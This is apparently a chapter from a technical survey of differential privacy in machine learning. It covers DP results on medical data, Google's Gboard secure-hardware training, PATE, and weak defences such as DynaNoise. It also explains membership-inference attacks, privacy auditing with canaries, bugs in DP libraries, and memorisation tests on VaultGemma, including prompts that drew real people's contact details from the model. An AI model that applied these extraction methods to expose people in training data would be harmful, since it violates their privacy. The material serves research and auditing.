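Results on medical data are more encouraging, at least for some kinds of image. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, and the table gives four of the results they collected. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 50%.

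| Data | Measure | Without DP (%) | Weaker guarantee (%) | Stronger guarantee (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT scans | AUC | 99.7 | 99.3 (ε = 8) | 92.0 (ε = 0.5) |
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 89.7 | 87.4 (ε = 7.9) | 84.0 (ε = 0.5) |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Accuracy | 99.1 | 95.3 (ε = 7.5) | 88.3 (ε = 0.9) |
| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69.1 | 61.2 (ε = 10) | 43.0 (ε = 3) |

The CT and X-ray results come from one study, and the speech and skin results from two others with different models and datasets, so the table doesn't prove that skin photographs are inherently harder. Many of the studies also omit δ or other details that readers need to compare them.

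Pretraining made a large difference here as well. In one of the X-ray studies, DP models trained from scratch learned nothing useful, while pretrained ones came close to the accuracy of models trained without DP. Nonmedical public data also worked. Pretraining on everyday photographs helped with brain scans, and pretraining on ordinary speech helped with disordered speech. These results weaken, but do not remove, the objection that pretraining works only when public and private data overlap.

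Mohammadi and colleagues also found that the loss in accuracy is often larger for some groups of patients than for others. Most of the studies did not check for this, so an average loss of two points could hide a much larger one for a minority.

### Google's keyboard

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has a very large number of users and uses models trained with DP. In the older system, phones calculated gradients from what their owners typed and sent those gradients to a server. People outside Google could not check what the server did next. Google Research announced a replacement in October 2026, and *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

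The new system relies on secure hardware, meaning processors that keep data hidden even from the machine's operator and can prove which software they are running. A contribution passes through four steps:

1. The phone receives an encryption key, together with a policy that names the only programs allowed to process its data.
2. It checks that a public log contains both the policy and the software of the service that manages the keys.
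3. It encrypts its training data and uploads it.
4. The key service, which also runs on secure hardware, releases the decryption key only to the programs in the policy.

The policy includes the source code of the training program, so anyone can read it and confirm that it limits each phone's influence and adds the promised noise. This is better than trusting a company's statement, but it still requires trust in the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses. Phones now upload their training data instead of gradients, so a successful attack on the hardware could expose more than before.

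Collecting the data first also improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The old system could use only phones that were charging and on Wi-Fi at the right moment. Training a Japanese model with it took 38 days and reached 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it.

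Gboard uses correlated noise, and the privacy guarantee depends on how often a phone contributes to training and how many steps separate its contributions. For an English model trained for 5,000 steps, the old system used some phones up to eight times, sometimes only 561 steps apart. The new system used each phone at most three times, at least 1,822 steps apart, which reduced the noise multiplier needed for the same guarantee from 9.54 to 5.16.

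Google then compared the new English model with the existing one in a live test, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the rate at which people corrected the keyboard's suggestions did not change. The privacy budget ρ, measured in zero-concentrated DP, fell to about a third, from 0.641 to 0.215. For Gaussian noise, μ = √(2ρ), so μ fell from 1.13 to 0.66. At a 1% false positive rate, an attacker could identify at most 4.7% of the contributors, compared with 11.6% before. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

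However, the largest model that Google has trained this way has only 10 million weights, a hundredth as many as VaultGemma. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the secure hardware and faster communication between the machines.

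## Testing the guarantee with attacks

A DP guarantee is a proof about an algorithm, but the software that developers run may not match that algorithm. Attacking the trained models is one way to check. Attacks are also the main way to measure how much models trained without DP leak. The results depend heavily on how strong the attack is and how the testers score it.

### Scoring membership inference

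Shokri and colleagues measured the accuracy of their shadow-model attack on an even mix of members and non-members. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) found that a much simpler attack was nearly as accurate. The attacker calculates the target model's loss on a record and answers "member" if the loss is below a fixed threshold, because training lowers the loss on training records.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure of a membership inference attack. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has an average accuracy of 50.05%. An attack that is right about each person 50.05% of the time has the same average accuracy, but only the first does any harm.

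The loss attack was better at recognising non-members than members. Its overall accuracy on a CIFAR-10 classifier was 60%, but it was right about only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members. It correctly classified all of the 1% with the highest loss as non-members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Suppose an attack identifies 5% of members at that rate. If half the candidates are members, about 98% of those it flags will be members. If only 1% of the candidates are members, about a third of those it flags will be. With the same 1% share, an attack that identified half the members at a 10% false positive rate would be right about less than 5% of those it flagged, which is too unreliable to act on.

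The loss attack fails at low false positive rates because some records are easy for any model. The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, corrects for this:

1. Train many shadow models on random subsets of similar data, so that the target record is in some training sets and not in others.
2. Measure each shadow model's loss on the record. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the rest.
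3. Measure the target model's loss on the record and divide the height of the "member" curve at that point by the height of the "non-member" curve. A large ratio is strong evidence of membership.

For an odd photograph of a car, the shadow models' losses might be about 0.5 when the photograph is in their training data and about 4 when it is not. A loss of 0.6 from the target model is then strong evidence that the photograph was in its training data. For an ordinary photograph, with a loss of about 0.01 in both cases, the same comparison provides almost no evidence, whereas an attack using a fixed threshold would label the photograph a member. At low false positive rates, the new attack identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks did.

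### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Membership inference gives very different results for a language model's pretraining and fine-tuning data. Pretraining uses so much text, usually in very few passes, that a single passage has little effect on the model. Fine-tuning typically makes several passes through a far smaller dataset, so each passage has more effect.

Flawed test sets once made several attacks on pretraining data appear to work. A popular one, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. A model tends to assign lower probability to text about recent events, so an attack can succeed by recognising new topics even if it can't tell a training article from another of the same age. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a classifier used only the words in each article, without access to any language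 model. It identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best attack proposed for WikiMIA. Removing duplicates from only one of the two groups can also make them differ.

Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test from Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers published the training text, its order and copies of the models from partway through training. Members were texts a model had processed by a given training step, and non-members were texts scheduled for later. The developers had shuffled the text, so the two groups differed only by chance, and classifiers that saw only the text did no better than guessing at telling them apart. Six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights also did no better than guessing, ranking a random member above a random non-member 49% to 51% of the time.

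This does not prove that pretraining data is safe. Wang and colleagues note that Jamie Hayes and colleagues have since succeeded with a stronger attack, though it takes an enormous amount of compute because it requires pretraining many reference models. An average over random text is also a poor measure of the risk to text that appears many times in the training data, such as the novel that Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced nearly word for word.

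Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, report better results on commercial models that return only text. They ask for the next word many times and estimate its probability from the answers. Across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, they identified an average of 42% of members at a 5% false positive rate. However, they used only 120 members and 120 non-members, so 5% of the non-members is six texts. The texts came from a successor to WikiMIA, and the two groups may again differ in age.

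The evidence for fine-tuning is much stronger. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from, using only tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Fine-tuning on the text has often still raised the correct token's probability at these positions. Where the top prediction is right, both models usually gave the correct token a high probability, so comparing them reveals little. The attack totals the increases and decreases in log-probability separately at the wrongly predicted tokens, then divides one total by the other.

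With GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text for three passes, this attack identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it identified 14.0%. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On a collection of news articles, using LoRA instead of adjusting all the weights cut the share of members the attack identified from 82.6% to 1.5% for GPT-2, but only from 99.0% to 17.6% for the larger Llama-2. LoRA can reduce leakage a lot, but there is no proven limit on what remains.

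### From an attack to a lower bound on ε

The DP limit on membership inference also works in reverse. If an attack does better than some ε allows, the training procedure cannot satisfy DP with that ε. A privacy audit uses this to calculate a lower bound:

1. Create a distinctive record, called a canary, such as an image with the wrong label.
2. Train many models with the canary and many without it.
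3. Attack every model and count the true and false positives.
4. Calculate ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate), the smallest ε consistent with those rates.

If the attack has a true positive rate of 5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 50 and ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. Subtracting a δ of 10⁻⁵ barely changes the result. If the auditor knows that the procedure's limits follow the Gaussian DP curve, the same rates imply a stronger bound, with μ at least 1.45, which corresponds to an ε of about 6.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

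These bounds treat the measured rates as exact. With 1,000 models of each kind, the auditor would have counted 50 true positives and one false positive. Another 1,000 models might easily have produced four or five false positives. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence lowers the bound from 3.9 to about 1.9. With 100,000 models of each kind, the bound is about 3.7.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited on that larger scale a variant of DP-SGD whose designers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with ε = 0.21. The canary was a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner, and the attack classified it as a member of the training set if a model's loss on it was below 2.64. This gave 4,922 true positives from 100,000 models trained with the canary and 174 false positives from another 100,000 trained without it. After a very cautious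 allowance for sampling error, ε had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

Tramèr and colleagues then found the cause. The code had accounted for the batch size twice, so the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096. With the correct noise, the model was much less accurate. They had chosen the canary and the threshold using separate models, because choosing them on the 200,000 models used to calculate the bound would have let chance results inflate it. They calculated that 1,000 models, which take about eight hours to train on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99% confidence.

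An audit can show that a privacy guarantee is false, but a failed attack does not prove that the guarantee holds, because a different canary might have exposed a violation.

### Audits from one training run

Training a large language model thousands of times to test it is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) instead uses many canaries in a single run. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once, and then uses the model to guess the result of each flip. The auditor can abstain where the evidence is weak.

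If training satisfies pure DP, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 800 are right. The limit is 80% at ε = 1.4, and after allowing for chance, the auditor can conclude that ε is at least about 1.2. The difficult part of the proof shows that guesses about many canaries in one model are nearly as informative as guesses about separate models.

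Steinke and colleagues, who had access to the weights throughout training, obtained a lower bound of 1.8 on ε for a CIFAR-10 classifier whose proved upper bound was 4, so the true value could be anywhere between the two. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that one-run audits of some algorithms do not appear to approach the true ε. One reason is that if a procedure exposes a single record completely and protects all the others, the auditor can be certain of only one guess, and a single correct guess could be luck.

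Canaries also have to be learnable. A completely random string stands out but may be too hard for a small LoRA adapter to memorise, while an ordinary email has too little detectable effect on the adapter. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, have a language model write the canaries at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The resulting text is strange but mostly grammatical. It contains no private data, so developers can read it and insert several copies to test how well training protects repeated records. The most revealing canaries were more random for adapters with more weights.

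Mitchell and colleagues also audit synthetic data, which are artificial records that a company generates with a fine-tuned model and releases in place of the real ones. A canary may never appear in these records but still shift their wording slightly. The auditor fine-tunes another model on the synthetic records, so that these small shifts accumulate in its weights, and tests that model for the original canaries. This method detected more leakage than comparing the texts directly.

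*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that doesn't require planting anything in the training data. Web text already contains random strings in known formats, such as shortened links and the hashes that programmers use to identify files. The auditor generates new strings in the same format and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the real one. The real and generated strings come from the same distribution, so this test avoids the flaw in WikiMIA, and it works on models that are already trained. The auditor still has to know which strings were in the training data. They also have to know how often each string appeared, because a string with many copies tests group privacy rather than the guarantee for one record.

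### Bugs in privacy software

Attacking a finished model can reveal that something is wrong but not where. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) test the program itself by running it on a small dataset and recording the output of every step that adds noise. They then run it on a neighbouring dataset, substituting the recorded outputs for the new ones. Calculations that should use only noisy outputs must give identical results in both runs, and any difference means that raw data has leaked into them. They also check how much the input to each noisy step changed between the runs. If the declared limit on how much one record can change a count is 1 but the count changes by 2, the program is adding too little noise.

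This needs no attack and no large training runs. In 12 open-source libraries, Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations, even though they stopped testing each algorithm at its first bug:

- **Diffprivlib**, in its linear regression, set the noise using only the lower end of a feature's range. If the range started at zero, the program could add no noise at all.
- **SmartNoise** removed extreme values from the data and then calculated covariances from the original version, so one outlier could have an unlimited effect.
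- **MOSTLY AI**'s synthetic data engine could run two noisy steps on the same column and count the cost of only one, so the true ε for that column was twice the reported value.
- **Opacus**, a library for DP-SGD, calculated the target batch size from the exact number of records, which is itself private if neighbouring datasets differ by one record. The leak matters mainly for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

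Many libraries also mishandled NaN, the value computers use for an undefined number. Comparisons with NaN usually come out false, so a check such as "if x is above the limit, reduce it" leaves it unchanged. Most of these bugs would be hard to find by attacking models trained on ordinary data, because they depend on unusual records or settings.

### Two tests of VaultGemma

Google proved VaultGemma's privacy guarantee and also tested the model for memorisation. For the *VaultGemma* report, testers sampled about a million passages spread evenly across the model's training sources. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original continuation. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted outputs that differed from the original by up to 10%. The same kind of test detected memorisation in every Gemma model trained without DP.

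In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* with passages that a model was much more likely to have memorised. They selected 14,460 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, keeping only those that occur in it at least five times and whose first half always has the same continuation.

| Model | Exact completions, one attempt (%) | Exact completions, best of five attempts (%) |
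|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 | not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6 | not given |

Both results can be right, because VaultGemma's guarantee treats every copy of a sequence as a separate record. Most passages in an even sample probably occur once or a few times. For a passage in five sequences, group privacy weakens the guarantee from ε = 2 to ε = 10, so the copies can multiply the probability of a given completion by up to 22,000 instead of 7.4. If a model trained without the passage had a one in 10,000 chance of completing it, five copies could make it almost certain to do so.

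Five copies would not be enough for a model to reproduce a random string. One completion shown by Diwan and colleagues is the second half of a 40-character hash, which a model has practically no chance of guessing. By the group privacy formula, five copies would raise that chance to at most about one in 80,000, and ten copies to at most about one in two. If the guarantee is sound, VaultGemma was probably trained on more than five copies of the reproduced hashes. This is quite plausible, since five is only the minimum number of copies in the Pile, and Google's sampling could add more. Google has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot count the copies.

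The table probably overstates how much DP itself reduced memorisation. Gemma 2 2B has twice as many weights as VaultGemma, and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is closer in size, but its developers trained it on different data. VaultGemma is also a weaker model, so it would complete fewer predictable passages even if none of the models had memorised anything.

Diwan and colleagues also looked for personal data. They sent VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "You can call Sarah at", using ten common first names, and searched the web for the details it produced. Two answers matched real people. In one, the model gave the full name of a council employee in London, the council's web address and a real email address.

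They say that this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. A model that has learned common surnames, the names of large employers and the usual format of work email addresses will sometimes combine them into a real address. To separate memorisation from coincidence, a tester would need to know what was in the training data, or at least how often a model trained without these people's details would produce them by chance.

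### Defences without a guarantee

Many developers find the accuracy cost of DP too high and use defences that have no proof behind them. Some of these change the training, and others disguise the model's outputs. DynaNoise, which Forough and Haddadi, in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, proposed in 2026, adds noise to a classifier's scores each time someone queries it. Models tend to be most confident about records they trained on, so confident answers get more noise. The variance is

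σ₀² × (1 + λ × (1 − H / ln k)),

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, k is the number of labels, and σ₀² and λ are settings. The bracketed term 1 − H / ln k is 0 for a completely uncertain answer and 1 for a certain one. The defence then evens out the probabilities and returns them. It requires no retraining and almost no extra computation.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10. MemGuard slightly changes the output probabilities to confuse an attacker's classifier. HAMP trains the model to be less confident and also replaces its output probabilities with less confident ones.

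| Defence | Model accuracy (%) | Success of confidence attack (%) | Success of likelihood-ratio attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| MemGuard | 78.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| HAMP | 74.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| DynaNoise | 78.1 | 50.1 | 53.4 |

DynaNoise seems to provide nearly complete protection with very little loss of accuracy, but the attacks used to test it were weak. The confidence attack classifies a record as a member if the top probability is above 0.9. If a defence pushes nearly every top probability below 0.9, the attack classifies nearly every record as a non-member and scores about 50%. An attacker who knew about the defence would lower the threshold.

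The likelihood-ratio attack used only three shadow models, all trained without the defence, and pooled their losses instead of fitting curves for each record. Pooling discards the correction for easy records, which is what makes the attack strong. On the undefended model, the attack did slightly worse than a simple loss threshold, which scored 61.8%. Forough and Haddadi acknowledge that an attacker could average the answers to repeated queries (averaging a hundred would cut the noise to a tenth), and that DynaNoise does not cover attacks that need only the predicted label.

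*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) had already criticised such tests, partly because they average over all records, when each person cares about their own. It gives the example of an absurd defence that reveals only whether one particular person's record was in the training data. In a test on 50,000 records, an attack on this defence has a true positive rate at most 0.002 percentage points above its false positive rate, so the defence looks almost perfectly private.

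"Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading" retested five published defences on CIFAR-10, using canaries that resembled the most vulnerable records and attacks adapted to each defence. The defences leaked about ten times as much as the standard evaluation had measured, and their ranking changed completely. A very similar problem occurred with defences against adversarial examples, which designers also tested with attacks that ignored the defence.

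### The case for very weak guarantees

Aerni and colleagues also objected that designers compare their defences with poor versions of DP-SGD. None of the five original papers had included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the designers insisted on a moderate guarantee such as ε ≤ 8. But a defence with no guarantee should be compared with DP-SGD at whatever noise level gives the same accuracy. Aerni and colleagues trained a model using recent improvements to DP-SGD and so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless. The model reached at least 88% accuracy, similar to the other defences, and leaked less than all five of them under the stronger attacks. It needed about as much computation as the least demanding alternatives they studied.

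This may work because real attackers know much less than the formal analysis assumes, and because clipping limits each record's influence on every step even when there is little noise. Some organisations already use DP this way, with ε as high as 50.

A developer who uses very light DP-SGD gives up the main advantage of DP, its formal guarantee. At ε = 50, the formal limit allows an attacker to identify practically every member, so the only evidence for privacy is that attacks have failed, as with DynaNoise. The result also comes from small image classifiers, and five copies of a record could leak much more than one. Very light DP-SGD is a sensible default for developers who would otherwise use no protection or an untested heuristic, but they should audit it with canaries and not advertise the ε as a guarantee.

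## Noisy voting by teacher models

DP-SGD adds noise to gradients, so it works only for models that learn by gradient descent. Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) leaves training unchanged and adds noise to an ensemble's votes instead. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced the method, which has six steps:

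1. Split the private records into parts that do not overlap.
2. Train one ensemble member, called a teacher, on each part.
3. Show the teachers a public example that has no label, and count their votes.
4. Add random noise to each label's count.
5. Release only the label with the highest noisy count.
6. Repeat this for a limited number of public examples, train a new model, the student, on the results, and publish the student.

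The first three steps resemble partition aggregation, where a plain vote is enough to limit the effect of poisoned records, but a plain vote is not enough for privacy. Suppose 249 teachers judge a scan and "malignant" wins by 125 votes to 124 because one patient's record swayed one teacher. Without that record, the answer would certainly have been "benign". An attacker who knows all the other records could therefore learn from this one label that the patient was in the data, and the vote does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε.

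The teachers have to stay secret because they trained without any privacy protection and may have memorised records. The public could query their noisy vote directly, but every answer adds to the privacy loss, so the service would eventually have to stop. The student learns only from public examples and noisy labels, so using it is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. Anyone can therefore query it without limit or inspect its weights.

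The proof holds even if one record completely changes the teacher trained on it, so the guarantee also covers all the records in one part together. If a developer puts all of a person's records in the same part, the privacy unit becomes the person, without increasing ε. For example, if two hundred hospitals each trained a teacher on their own data, the guarantee would cover each hospital's entire dataset.

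### The noisy vote

The original version used Laplace noise. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, switched to Gaussian noise, which gives

released label = the label i with the largest nᵢ + N(0, σ²),

where nᵢ is the number of teachers that vote for label i and N(0, σ²) is a fresh random draw from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation σ.

Suppose 250 teachers cast 180, 50 and 20 votes for three labels, and σ is 40. The runner-up overtakes the winner if the noise closes a gap of 130 votes. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of √2 × 40, or 56.6, so the noise would have to be 2.3 standard deviations out, which happens 1.1% of the time. The third label overtakes the winner only 0.2% of the time. In general,

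chance of a wrong winner ≤ Σ Φ(−(n₁ − nᵢ) / (σ√2)),

where n₁ is the winner's count and the sum covers all the other labels.

Each extra label is another chance for the noise to produce a wrong winner, so the type of noise matters more when there are many labels. According to the two papers' formulas, a label that trails by four times the noise scale wins 0.2% of the time with Gaussian noise but up to 2.7% of the time with Laplace noise. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) also tested other bell-like noise distributions and found Gaussian noise close to the best for this purpose.

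### Why agreement is cheap

Changing one record can move one teacher's vote to another label, which changes two counts by 1 each. A single answer therefore has μ of at most √2/σ, or 0.035 when σ is 40, whatever the votes are. For 1,000 answers, the bound is 1.12, which corresponds to ε of about 5 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

This worst case is too pessimistic when the teachers agree. In the example, moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up raises the runner-up's chance of winning from 1.08% to 1.18%, so an observer will almost always see the same label either way. If the teachers had split 125 to 125, moving one vote would have changed the probabilities from 50% each to 51.4% and 48.6%. If all 250 teachers had agreed, the change would have been too small to matter.

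Papernot and colleagues calculated the privacy loss from the votes the teachers actually cast. For 100 labels on MNIST, this gave ε = 2.04, compared with 5.80 for the worst-case calculation.

Teachers also tend to agree when they are right. Answering a question that splits them uses a lot of the privacy budget and probably produces a bad label, so the 2018 paper's "confident" version leaves such questions unanswered. It adds noise with a large standard deviation σ₁ to the top count and compares the result with a threshold T. If the noisy count reaches T, the teachers vote as usual, with less noise. Otherwise the student discards the example. The noise in the check has to be large because the check uses some of the privacy budget on every question, whether or not the teachers answer.

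For the 250 MNIST teachers, T was 200 and σ₁ was 150, which makes the filter rather weak. A unanimous vote passes 63% of the time, and a top count of 100 passes 25% of the time. Larger ensembles can filter better. For an ensemble of 5,000 teachers with T = 3,500 and σ₁ = 1,500, a unanimous vote passes 84% of the time and a top count of 2,000 passes 16%.

An "interactive" version also compares the votes with the student's predictions, so that the teachers mostly answer where the student disagrees with them. Where the student agrees with the teachers and is confident, it trains on its own prediction.

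### Results from the first two papers

The table gives results for MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), census records used to predict income (Adult), and 150 printed symbols in many fonts (Glyph). The Glyph experiment used 5,000 teachers, and the others used 250 each. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the private data without DP.

| Dataset | Version | Labels released | ε | Student accuracy (%) | Without DP (%) |
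|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0 | 99.2 |
| MNIST | Confident | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | Original | 500 | 5.04 | 82.7 | 92.8 |
| SVHN | Original | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7 | 92.8 |
| SVHN | Confident | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| Adult | Original | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| Adult | Confident | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7 | 85.0 |
| Glyph | Original | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
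| Glyph | Confident | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| Glyph | Interactive | 4,341 | 0.84 | 73.2 | 82.2 |

The student can be much more accurate than its teachers. In the original MNIST experiment, the average teacher was 83.9% accurate and the noisy vote 93.2%, but the student reached 98.0% with only 100 labels. It also had about 9,000 unlabelled digits from which to learn what digits look like, so it needed the labels mainly to match each group of similar images to a digit. This works less well when the categories do not form clear groups. Glyph is a harder test because some of its symbols look alike and at least 10% of its images have the wrong label. On Glyph, the student remained seven to ten percentage points below the model trained without DP.

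### Publishing ε without leaking data

An ε calculated from the teachers' votes depends on the private data, so publishing its exact value can reveal information about that data. If one unusual record makes a teacher disagree with the others, ε rises slightly. An attacker who knows the remaining records could calculate ε with and without that record and see which value matches the published one.

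Papernot and colleagues solve this by adding noise to ε before publishing it. They scale the noise to how much ε could change if the votes were slightly different, which is usually very little when the teachers agree. The table above gives the values without this noise. With it, the confident version's ε rises to about 2.5, give or take 0.4, for MNIST and to about 5.5 for SVHN, and the interactive result on Glyph rises from 0.84 to 1.00.

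A worst-case calculation doesn't depend on the votes, so it needs no such protection, and Gaussian DP gives a tighter worst-case bound than the general rules these papers used for comparison. For MNIST, the 286 answers and the 640 threshold checks have a combined worst-case μ of 0.62, or ε of about 2.6, so using the votes in the calculation barely lowered ε. For SVHN, the answers alone have a worst-case ε of about 11, so using the votes halved it. The researchers also chose thresholds and noise levels by searching with full access to the private votes, and the published ε does not include the privacy loss from that search.

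### Asking the same question repeatedly

*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to publish a student instead of the noisy vote. The vote draws fresh noise each time, so an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly and count how often each label wins. In the example with 250 teachers, the runner-up wins about 1% of the time, so the attacker can infer a lead of about 130 votes. More noise makes this easier. With less noise, such as σ = 10, the runner-up would almost never win and the attacker would learn little about the lead. The attack recovered the vote counts almost exactly on MNIST and SVHN while staying within the usual privacy budgets.

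The vote counts can reveal things about the person whose record the models are classifying. Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict income from census records that left out education. When fewer than 75% of the models agreed, the researchers guessed that the person had a doctorate. In a test group where half the people had doctorates, 75% of these guesses were correct. Only about 1% of people in the full dataset have doctorates, and at that rate about 3% of the guesses would be correct. This doesn't violate DP, which protects only the people in the training data.

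### Comparison with DP-SGD

PATE works with any kind of model because the privacy proof does not depend on how the teachers learn. The Adult results come from random forests, which are collections of decision trees. On hospital records of diabetic patients, a random-forest student reached 93.9% accuracy at ε = 1.44, about the same as without DP.

PATE needs public examples that resemble the private ones and enough private data to train hundreds of teachers. Papernot and colleagues reported 98.0% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 2.04, compared with 97% at ε = 8 for the DP-SGD of Abadi and colleagues. But DP-SGD used no public data, while PATE's student trained on "public" digits from the MNIST test set, which were about as similar to the private digits as public data can be.

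*Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) made the comparison fairer by first training its DP-SGD model on PATE's public data. DP-SGD then reached about 96% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97% for PATE, and 74% to 75% on SVHN, compared with 63% to 66% for PATE. PATE probably did worse on SVHN because house numbers are harder to classify than handwritten digits, so training each teacher on only a small part of the data reduces its accuracy more. The comparison may still have favoured DP-SGD, because its pretraining presumably used the public images' labels, which PATE does not have, and because the PATE figures match ones that Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Individualized PATE*, describe as the accuracy of the votes, not of a trained student.

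Mühl and colleagues adapted PATE to let people choose different levels of privacy. Standard PATE has to give everyone the ε that the most cautious person wants. The adapted versions either use less cautious people's records for several teachers or give more weight to the votes of teachers trained on those records. With ε of 1, 2 and 3 for three groups of people, the number of labels on MNIST rose from 365 to more than 1,300, but accuracy did not improve. On SVHN, accuracy improved by at most three points.

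*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes another variant of PATE, which uses nearest neighbours (the private records most similar to each public example) instead of separately trained teachers, so it doesn't need to split the data.

### Errors on rare groups

*A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (Tran, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) showed that PATE can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on MNIST with only 500 eights for training and 5,000 of every other digit. At the same ε, PATE with 50 teachers was about twice as accurate on eights as DP-SGD. This may be because each teacher trains without noise, while the noise in DP-SGD tends to drown out rare classes.

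On SVHN, both methods classified fewer than 5% of eights correctly, even though the training set still had half as many eights as other digits. Halving a class should not reduce accuracy that much, so the models were probably poor to begin with, and the result is weak evidence about either method.

Uniyal and colleagues got the best results with 10 teachers. With 250 teachers on MNIST, each saw only two eights on average, and accuracy on eights fell to almost zero. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) reports a later analysis in which larger ensembles gave more robust predictions because the noise had less effect. These findings can both be true, because adding teachers helps until each has too few examples of a group, which happens much sooner for rare groups than for common ones.

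The confident version could make this worse. It is most likely to leave examples unlabelled when teachers disagree, and Wang and colleagues found that teachers disagree more about people from small groups.

*DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) examined image generators and also found much smaller disparities with PATE than with DP-SGD. But stronger privacy made PATE's generator produce even fewer images of the rare class, while the DP-SGD generator moved towards producing equal numbers of each class.

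### Choosing words by a private vote

A pretrained language model can replace the teachers without further training if each copy of it reads different private records. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes how to generate synthetic text this way. The developer puts private records into many parallel prompts, each asking for a similar text. The model calculates next-token probabilities for each prompt, and a DP procedure combines them and picks one token. The developer then adds this token to all the prompts and repeats the process.

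Noisy voting is a form of private prediction, in which users see only the outputs of a differentially private procedure, not the model or prompts behind them. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that the privacy loss in this setting grows with every answer. Each token of generated text counts as an answer, so a 500-token text needs 500 private votes.

Language models normally pick tokens at random according to their scores, and developers can use this randomness to reduce privacy loss. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) explains that if the developer limits each prompt's scores to a fixed range and adds them up across prompts, picking a token from the result is an exponential mechanism, so it is differentially private without added noise.

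Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, noticed that most of a token's score reflects grammar and general knowledge, which are not private. They also run the model on a prompt with no private record and limit only the difference:

score = public score + (1/B) × Σ clip(private score − public score).

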